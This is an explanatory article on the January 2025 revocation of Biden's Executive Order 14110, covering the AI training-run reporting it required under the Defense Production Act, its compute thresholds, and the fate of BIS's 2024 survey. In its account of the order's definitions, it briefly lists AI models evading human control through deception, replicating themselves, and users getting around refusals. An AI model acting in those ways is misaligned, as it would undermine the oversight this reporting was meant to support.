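# The January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the end of federal AI training-run reporting

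## What the 2023 order required AI developers to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it told the Department of Commerce to make companies report on the training of their largest AI models and on the computing clusters able to train them. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then Commerce had run one mandatory survey and proposed, but not finalized, a rule requiring quarterly reports.

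Section 4.2, a small part of a long order, required developers only to disclose information. It gave no official the power to stop a training run or delay a release, and developers did not have to hand over their models. The government would learn early who was training a very large model, how well the company protected it, and what the company's own tests had found.

### Why the order rested on the Defense Production Act

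An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities and deadlines for agencies and tell them how to use powers they already hold. It cannot create new powers over private companies, which must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. A later president can cancel an executive order with a signature. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the 2023 order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector, which is accurate for most of the order's text.

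Section 4.2 applied to private companies, so it needed statutory authority, and Biden invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Congress passed the act in response to the Korean War, modeling it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, to let the president steer domestic industry for national defense (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Its better-known powers let the president make companies prioritize government contracts, or expand production through loans and purchases. Section 4.2 used neither of these powers and cited the act as a whole, but the relevant power is in section 705 of the act, which lets the president collect information from industry.

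The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency responsible for the reporting, set out its case for using a law about industrial supply to require reports on AI safety tests when it proposed the quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products and will need more capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, or owned the hardware to do so, before it could judge whether to stimulate the industry. BIS also treated test results and security measures as facts about supply, because a model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can disable, is of little use to the armed forces. It added that adversaries might use the models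 to build weapons, and that the government needed to know of dangerous abilities in time to invest in countermeasures.

The argument is easiest to accept for the count of companies and clusters, which resembles other industry surveys. It is harder to accept for tests of whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, because the government's interest there is at least as much public safety as procurement. The statute's breadth supports the argument in that case. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 also largely lets the president decide what information is necessary.

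### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the requirements; BIS sent out its survey two days before the deadline. The developers' duty applied to any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or demonstrating an intent to develop one. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), defines this as a model that learned from broad data, generally without human labeling, that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

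- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition covered models regardless of their safeguards. A model that could help with a weapon still counted if its developer had trained it to refuse, presumably because users can sometimes get around refusals and anyone who steals the model can try to remove them.

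Section 4.2(a)(i) required these companies to tell the government "on an ongoing basis" about any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, and about the physical and digital protections around the training process. The government could therefore learn about a planned run before the model existed. Of the information the section required, this advance notice is the hardest to replace with public sources, because companies usually announce a model when they release it.

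Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. A company may own a model whose weights are stored on a cloud provider's machines, so reports of both ownership and possession would have let officials see where the copies were as well as who owned them.

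Finally, developers had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous abilities or flaws, and the measures they had taken in response. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance for such tests within 270 days. Until that guidance existed, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model replicating or spreading itself.

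During this interim period, developers had to disclose the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," so a developer that had not tested for biological risks had no results to report on them. Officials could have inferred something from the absence of results, but how much they learned about a model's dangers depended on how thoroughly its developer had tested for them. NIST's guidance was supposed to give the tests a common basis.

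Section 4.2(a)(ii) required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This would have applied to a cloud company that had such a cluster but trained no models of its own. Section 4.2(c) separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models.

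### The computing thresholds

A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a model it is planning will perform well at dangerous tasks. Section 4.2(b) therefore told Commerce to define technical conditions for the models and clusters that had to be reported, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. In the meantime the order supplied its own:

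| What triggers a report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 such operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 such operations per second for training AI, in a single data center, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s |

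An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are how computers represent decimals. Biological sequence data means strings such as DNA or the amino acids of a protein. The order doesn't explain why the threshold for models trained mainly on this data is a thousand times lower, but specialized biological models are generally much smaller than general-purpose ones, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them.

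Section 4.2 does not explain why it uses computing power as the trigger either. One practical advantage is that a developer must plan and pay for computing power before training begins, so both the developer and the government can estimate the size of a run in advance. Tests for danger require a model that is at least partly trained. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable. And because runs of this size are very expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies from reporting. However, better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that it was meant to cover. The order addressed this problem by requiring Commerce to update the reporting conditions. The threshold became a subject of dispute when BIS proposed its rule.

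The interim test was also cruder than the definition it stood in for. It covered "any model" above the computing threshold, regardless of parameter count or ability to perform dangerous tasks. A biological model with ten billion parameters falls short of the definition's "tens of billions", but training it on about 1.7 trillion units of sequence would take more than 10^23 operations. Read literally, section 4.2(b) required a report on such a model.

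### A worked example

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

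Training a model with 10^12 parameters (one trillion) on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens (17 trillion) would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 0.96 × 10^26 operations and would not have triggered a report. A developer just over the threshold could have avoided reporting by using a few percent less training data.

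Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a cluster needs 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips to reach the hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a developer might get 40% of the theoretical speed, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would reach the model reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

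The model and cluster thresholds applied independently. With 50,000 chips, the same training run would take 58 days, and the developer would still have had to report the model even though the cluster was too small to report. The same was true if a company split its 100,000 chips between two distant sites, because the order counted only machines in a single data center. A cluster used only to answer users' questions could also be reportable if it had the capacity to train a large model.

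The order did not specify numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number, which greatly affects how many chips would make a cluster reportable. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, with some loss of accuracy. If 8-bit operations counted toward the theoretical maximum, a chip rated at 10^15 operations per second would instead be rated at 2 × 10^15, and about 50,000 chips would be enough to make a cluster reportable. The estimate for the model would stay the same, since the rule of thumb counts operations regardless of how fast a chip performs them.

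### The power to compel answers

Section 705 of the DPA authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power extends to studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS calls these studies industrial base assessments, and Neenan and Nicastro describe them as the most common use of section 705.

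The president must issue regulations on the use of this power. They must require officials, before starting an inquiry, to define its scope and purpose and to confirm that no federal agency already has adequate and authoritative data on the subject. A person under subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to a record of the testimony.

If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully failing to provide required information is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible compared with the price of 100,000 AI chips, so the court order and the threat of prison are the stronger deterrents. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional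 Research Service.

Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential, or for which the company requests confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. BIS went further in its Federal Register notice and promised to treat everything that companies submitted under the proposed rule as confidential. These protections make it less risky for developers to tell the government about security weaknesses and failed tests. They also mean that outsiders cannot check what the government knows, and that the reporting duty was never a source of information for the public.

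The DPA gives these powers to the president, who can delegate them to other officials. In 2012, President Obama's Executive Order 13603, on national defense resources preparedness, delegated the section 705 power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department then passed it to BIS. This delegation does not depend on Biden's 2023 AI order, which told Commerce to use its existing power to collect particular facts from a particular industry. Executive Order 13603 was still in force in September 2026, when Trump amended its energy provisions, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (*Fingerlakes1.com*, 2026).

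Most of the statute expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the next expiry date was 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August text for a stopgap funding bill, moves that date to 11 December 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, with funding to the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Under section 705's own wording, the power to obtain information lasts for two years after the act ceases to be in effect, although the U.S. Code also refers readers to the general expiry date for the section's termination.

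## The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it on his first day back in office, and that he would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party adopted the promise to cancel the order in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. Trump and his party objected to the order as a whole and did not single out the reports on training runs.

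### One item in a list of 78

Trump signed Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration. Most of its text, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), is a list of the Biden orders and memoranda it revoked, lettered from (a) to (zzz). Trump put the total at 78 in a follow-up order that March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Its entry gives only the order's number, date and title. Trump set no transition period and did not replace the order.

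In the order's opening section, Trump justified revoking all 78 documents by attacking Biden's diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, and did not mention AI. He also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under those documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. They had 45 days, until 6 March, to suggest further Biden actions to cancel and any replacements.

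The reasons specific to AI came three days later, in Executive Order 14179. In the text printed as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the United States must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He then set out what officials should do about the work that agencies had already done under Biden's order:

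1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to review all of it immediately.
2. Together with agency heads, they had to identify anything that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it.
3. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as appropriate and within the law.
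4. Where that took time, officials had to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

This made it easy to find a conflict, since an action qualified if it merely might get in the way of American dominance. The words "or propose" are there because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it can cancel a final regulation, and the exemptions covered that waiting period. Even if BIS had finished its rule before the inauguration, officials could have used any exemption in it to excuse developers from reporting while they worked on canceling it.

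Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The budget office issued replacements on 3 April 2025, and the White House published the plan on 23 July.

The U.S. Code attributes the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, signed on 20 January. The revocation is often credited instead to Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, including by Trump. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179. The mistake is understandable, because the first section of Executive Order 14179 states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives." But none of its later sections names a policy to revoke,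 and section 5 describes Biden's order as already revoked.

### What the revocation changed in law

Biden addressed section 4.2 to the Secretary of Commerce rather than to companies. When Trump revoked the order, Commerce no longer had to collect more reports, finish the rule or update the thresholds. The interim thresholds also ended, since they existed only in the order's text. A developer that began a training run of more than 10^26 operations on 21 January did not have to tell BIS about it unless BIS sent a new demand under some other authority.

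BIS still had such an authority. A president cannot amend a statute, so the DPA, including section 705, did not change. Executive Order 14148 also contains a standard disclaimer that it does not impair the authority the law grants to a department or its head. More importantly, its list of revoked orders does not include Executive Order 13603, the 2012 delegation printed in the notes to the U.S. Code.

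The secretary could therefore have sent developers a new survey with the same questions as the old one, after the preliminary checks that section 705 requires. Trump could have stopped it at any time, and his order of 23 January made plain that he would not welcome it. The president's policy, rather than a lack of legal power, kept BIS from asking. BIS has kept surveying other industries. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

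The revocation did not cancel BIS's proposed rule for quarterly reports either. An agency publishes a proposed rule in its own name, and the proposal stays pending until the agency finalizes or withdraws it. In theory BIS could have finalized the rule under the DPA alone, although it would have had to rewrite its explanation of the rule, which relied heavily on Biden's order.

Trump also did not tell BIS to destroy the answers that companies had already given. Section 705(d) still protected those answers, because its protection does not depend on the executive order that prompted the request.

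Under section 706 of the DPA, the end of an order issued under the act does not block a lawsuit or prosecution over an offense committed while the order was in force. If a company had willfully ignored the mandatory survey in 2024, prosecutors could in principle still have charged it after the revocation. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court for an injunction to enforce compliance.

### Whether section 705 is still in force

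On 5 December 2026 it is, but the current extension runs out on 11 December. Section 705 belongs to Title VII of the DPA, and section 717 ends most of that title on a date that Congress keeps moving:

| Law | When it passed into law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
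| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Congress missed the first of these deadlines, causing the autumn 2025 lapse noted by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records the November extension, and its 2026 update records the December one. The latest extension is a single sentence in a long stopgap funding bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire.

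The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear. If the two extra years in the section's own wording apply, BIS could have sent out a compulsory survey during the lapse, in October 2025. But section 717, titled *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, ends all of Title VII except three sections, and section 705 is not one of them. The exceptions cover liability for complying with the act, voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign takeovers. Congress added them in 2003, 1971 and 1991 respectively, but has never exempted section 705.

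On the other hand, the two extra years would be pointless if section 705 expired along with everything else. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the extra time as a period for checking how companies behaved while the act was in force. Officials could then audit that conduct after a lapse, but they would have a weaker basis for a new survey about future training runs. A company would have a reasonable argument for challenging such a survey in court.

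The Defense Production Act expired in October 1990 and again in March 1992, and both times Congress later backdated the renewal to the day of expiry. A company that ignored a demand during a lapse therefore could not be sure that Congress wouldn't renew the act retroactively.

Another extension looks likely but is not certain. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that the White House had suggested funding the government through 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December toward combining a stopgap funding bill with the annual defense bill. Congress has used both kinds of bill to extend the DPA in the past 13 months and could use either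 again. The bill would have to extend the act expressly, because funding the government does not by itself renew it.

### The regulatory freeze

On 20 January Trump also signed a memorandum titled "Regulatory Freeze Pending Review", which applied to agencies across the executive branch and was not specific to AI. Incoming presidents of both parties have issued similar ones. Its effect depended on how far each rule had progressed:

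| Stage of the rule on 20 January 2025 | What the agency had to do |
|---|---|
| The agency had not sent it to the Federal Register | Hold it until an agency head chosen by Trump had reviewed and approved it |
| The agency had sent it, but it had not appeared | Withdraw it for the same review |
| It had appeared, but had not taken effect | Consider postponing it for 60 days |

The freeze covered new proposals as well as final rules, with exceptions for emergencies. BIS had published its proposal for quarterly reports in September 2024 and was still working on the final rule. The freeze did not withdraw the proposal, but BIS could not issue the final rule until an official chosen by Trump approved it. After the 23 January order, such an official had strong reason to refuse.

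The same applied to Commerce's January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. Revoking Biden's order removed only part of the proposal's legal basis, because the proposal also drew on an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021.

### The Biden measures that Trump left standing

Trump did not cancel all of Biden's AI policy on his first day. Several measures were missing from the list, including some that Biden had issued only days earlier:

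| Measure | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Guided the use of AI by defense and intelligence agencies, and made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for voluntary model tests | Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda |
| Budget office memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Set rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | The budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
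| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Offered federal land for AI data centers | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14144, January 2025 | Dealt with cybersecurity, including AI for cyber defense | Trump amended it in June 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Controlled exports of advanced chips and of some model weights | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule |

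The diffusion rule has the closest connection to training-run reports. BIS wrote it under export-control law, so it did not depend on Biden's 2023 order. It applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, so that threshold remained in a federal regulation for a few months after the revocation. The rule was a poor substitute for the reporting duty because it required a license to send such weights abroad but no report from a developer that trained a model in the United States and kept it there.

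### The arguments for and against

Trump complained that Biden's AI policy was ideological and that it held back American companies. The first complaint fits other parts of the 2023 order, such as its section on equity and civil rights, better than it fits section 4.2. The tests that developers initially had to report under section 4.2 concerned dangers such as help with biological weapons.

The complaint still has some bearing on section 4.2. Biden's definition of red-team testing mentioned discriminatory outputs among the flaws testers might look for, and NIST was supposed to write guidance that would shape later reports. Steve DelBianco, who leads the technology trade association NetChoice, argued in 2024 that reporting test results amounted to censorship in practice, because officials would be looking for bias and disinformation. He was predicting how officials would use the reports,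 and the order was revoked before anyone could test that prediction.

Republicans in Congress made the economic complaint before the election. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, warned at a hearing in March 2024 that the reporting requirements could scare away innovators. In his December 2025 order, Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

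This is hard to defend as a description of section 4.2. The section required disclosure but gave officials no power to stop anything, and its thresholds excluded small companies. American developers also kept releasing frontier models (those at or near the most capable of their time) during the 15 months the order was in force. But quarterly reporting had not begun, so those months show little about how burdensome the full system would have been. Developers could also reasonably worry that Commerce would lower the thresholds to include many more companies, which it could have done without asking Congress.

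Biden's officials thought the information was useful. Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, said in January 2024 that the reports would let the government review safety data whenever a company trained a new large model. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, rejected the idea that safety measures slow a technology down. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, he pointed to the early railroads, where better brakes and signals let trains run faster. The comparison supports safety standards in general more than it supports section 4.2, which set no standard for models to meet. BIS made a better argument for reporting alone, which was that officials need time to prepare countermeasures.

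Defenders of the reporting duty can also point out that Trump could have kept it by revoking Biden's civil rights provisions and leaving section 4.2 in force, or by reissuing that section in an order of his own. He identified no harm from the reports in either of his January orders.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on legal grounds that Biden had turned a Korean War law meant to encourage production into a tool for regulating AI. On this view, Congress should decide whether developers must report, and a president should not stretch an old statute to require it. Section 705 is broad enough that BIS had a serious counterargument, but the revocation ended the dispute before a court could rule on it.

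Trump has since read the DPA broadly himself. Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act in July 2025, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how his administration has used the law to support energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York ($42 million) and upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants (up to $425 million). Officials have justified such projects partly by the need to lower energy costs. Having treated a pipeline as essential to national defense, Trump would have little trouble making the same case for information about frontier AI if he wanted it.

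## The January 2024 survey and what became of the answers

BIS is known to have used its power to compel answers about frontier AI once before the revocation. On 26 January 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Most of the official information about the survey comes from two White House fact sheets and a few sentences in BIS's September 2024 Federal Register notice, which proposed the quarterly reports. None of these documents includes the questionnaire, a list of recipients or the number of replies.

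### Who received the survey and what it asked

BIS chose the recipients, and a company it overlooked had no duty to come forward, so the survey could add detail about known developers but was unlikely to uncover an unknown one. BIS did not name the companies. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, reported that officials had spent the preceding days telling companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to expect a reporting requirement. Those four are likely recipients, though the warning does not prove that BIS surveyed them.

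The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that Commerce had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers", but BIS mentioned only companies that were developing or planning models. Both accounts can be right, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power and also build models. However, a cloud company that trained no models of its own may not have received the survey, even though section 4.2 covered its clusters.

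BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The survey also went to companies that were only planning a model, so this estimate is not a count of recipients. The lower bound of zero is odd because BIS already had answers to its survey. BIS also cited a public analysis by the research group Epoch AI, rather than its own data, to support a related statement about the size of existing models. It may have been avoiding any figure that could reveal what a few companies had told it in confidence.

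The notice describes the questions only by citing section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, so they must have covered training activities and plans, the security of training and of model weights, red-team tests, and computing clusters. The notice does not make clear how much detail BIS requested on each.

The deadline is also missing. Under the survey regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the deadline in the letter that accompanies each survey and generally extends it by no more than two weeks. Under the same regulations, an answer is noncompliant if it gives only totals where a question asks for specifics, and a nondisclosure agreement with a cloud provider or an outside tester does not excuse an omission. BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could include a well-funded AI laboratory.

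At least some companies complied, since BIS referred in the notice to "companies that completed the survey" and set out what the proposed rule would require of those that had already submitted complete information. It is unclear from this wording whether other companies had sent partial answers or none. BIS did not mention any refusals or subpoenas.

### What officials said about it in 2024

Commerce Secretary Raimondo described the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford on the day BIS issued it, a date given in Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). She said the government would review safety data whenever a company trained a new large model. That would be a continuing duty, which a single survey does not create.

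Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers "now must share this information" without mentioning a survey. Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2024) concluded only in September, after reading the proposed rule, that the announcement had apparently referred to one. The notice supports this narrower reading. Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered fully would have reported any changes "since the survey", which suggests that BIS had not been collecting updates in the meantime.

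Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, described a more ambitious purpose, telling the Associated Press that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The survey could not establish that, because companies were reporting on their own tests and, as Boak noted, did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials therefore could not reliably compare one developer's results with another's. Omri Weinberg, a co-founder of the security company DoControl, questioned in the Techstrong.ai article how effective self-reporting would be.

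Members of Congress focused on whether Commerce should collect the information at all. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that the companies involved had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. She replied that modern defense depends on technologies such as AI, data centers and drones. The exchange appears in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that sided with Obernolte. At another hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, a member objected that developers had to "regularly hand over highly sensitive proprietary data". That fairly described Biden's order, but the January survey was the only collection BIS described in its September notice.

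*Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a White House fact sheet published on 30 October, gives the fullest official account of the answers in a single sentence. It states that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training. The sentence includes no numbers and does not indicate whether any of the tests had found something dangerous.

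BIS did not publicly report what it had learned either. In its 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, BIS called the January exercise a "pilot survey" and gave no findings. In the next sentence, BIS predicted that information from the proposed quarterly reports "will be vital" for making AI safe and reliable. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, combined the two sentences and reported the prediction as a finding of the pilot. The word "pilot" suggests that BIS was partly testing its questions, but BIS did not explain which features of the proposed rule, if any, came from the pilot.

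### What companies could report before any model crossed the threshold

BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time of the survey, was reportedly below it. If BIS had asked only about finished models above the threshold, it would have received very few answers.

A developer arranges its computing power well before a large run begins, so its plans could give officials early notice of a reportable model. Suppose that in January 2024 a company expected to have 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the summer. Each chip has a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% of that speed they would together perform 10^19 operations per second. The cluster would be only a quarter of the reportable size, but it could reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about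 116 days. An official who knew of the plan could expect a reportable model by about the end of the year.

Early answers about security could be useful for a similar reason. If a company described weak protections in early 2024, officials had time to press for improvements before it built a more powerful model that someone could steal. Companies with no plans for a large run also gave BIS useful information, because part of the agency's stated purpose was to learn how many American developers the defense industry could draw on. Lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Government Contracts, that they expected the government to use the survey results to identify models secure enough for national defense and gaps it might help companies close.

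Plans are less reliable than records of past activity, since a late delivery of chips can postpone a training run by months. BIS's page for survey recipients describes their forecasts as speculative and for "aggregate, statistical purposes". Aggregation suits a survey of several hundred manufacturers, where individual errors tend to cancel out, but not a survey of a few AI developers, where a single company's plan could matter more to national security than the total.

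### Who may see the answers

BIS's regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, automatically treats every survey answer as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA. The under secretary for industry and security, who heads BIS, decides whether to make the national-defense exception. BIS explained in the Federal Register when it issued the regulation in 2015 that the president had delegated this decision to the secretary of commerce, who passed it to the under secretary. The power to make an exception passed from Biden's officials to Trump's in January 2025.

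BIS also said in 2015 that "confidential" in this regulation does not mean classified. Unless an official separately classified the AI answers, the rules on security clearances and classified computer networks did not apply to them, even though the answers may have described how to find and reach some of the most valuable software in the world. BIS knew that storage was a problem. In September 2024, when it already had the survey answers, it called the information it wanted for the quarterly reports "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

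The regulation does not specify whether giving an answer to another agency counts as disclosure. BIS conducts its surveys at the request of other agencies and chooses the recipients with them, which suggests that it expects to share at least its analysis. A strict ban on sharing answers would also have worked against Biden's order, which required companies to inform the federal government, not just Commerce. But agencies do not automatically have access to each other's data, and BIS noted in 2015 that it may have to request information another agency already has because it cannot access that agency's data. The September 2024 notice does not name any agency that saw the AI answers.

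Members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has nine exemptions. Two are relevant here:

- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, provided that the statute leaves no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. BIS can argue that section 705(d) qualifies.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied it to information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

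The second exemption is the safer one for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), since training plans and security measures easily fall under it. In the instructions for an earlier survey, BIS told companies that even the fact of their participation was exempt. If it takes the same position on the AI survey, a requester could not obtain the list of recipients. The blank questionnaire should be easier to get, because it contains no information from companies and FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material.

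BIS told companies in the same instructions that it would publish their information only in aggregated form. With so few AI developers, even a total could reveal too much. If three companies reported their planned computing power and BIS published the sum, each could subtract its own figure to learn its two rivals' combined total.

FOIA's exemptions do not justify withholding records from Congress, so a committee could ask BIS for the answers. But Section 705(d) has no express exception for Congress, and BIS could cite it to resist the request.

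### Whether BIS still has the answers

The review Trump began with Executive Order 14179 would have covered the survey, but canceling a policy does not authorize an agency to destroy the records produced under that policy.

The Federal Records Act almost certainly covers completed responses to a mandatory survey. It applies to information that an agency receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's work or for its content. An agency may destroy such records only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. The schedule either sets a period after which the agency may destroy a type of record or marks it for permanent preservation. Willfully and unlawfully destroying federal records is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

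BIS's survey regulations set no retention period, so when BIS may delete the AI answers depends on the retention schedule for its survey files. BIS probably still has the answers, unless a short schedule has already run out. This conclusion rests on the law rather than on any statement by BIS, and it does not show that anyone has used the answers since January 2025. The confidentiality rule is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

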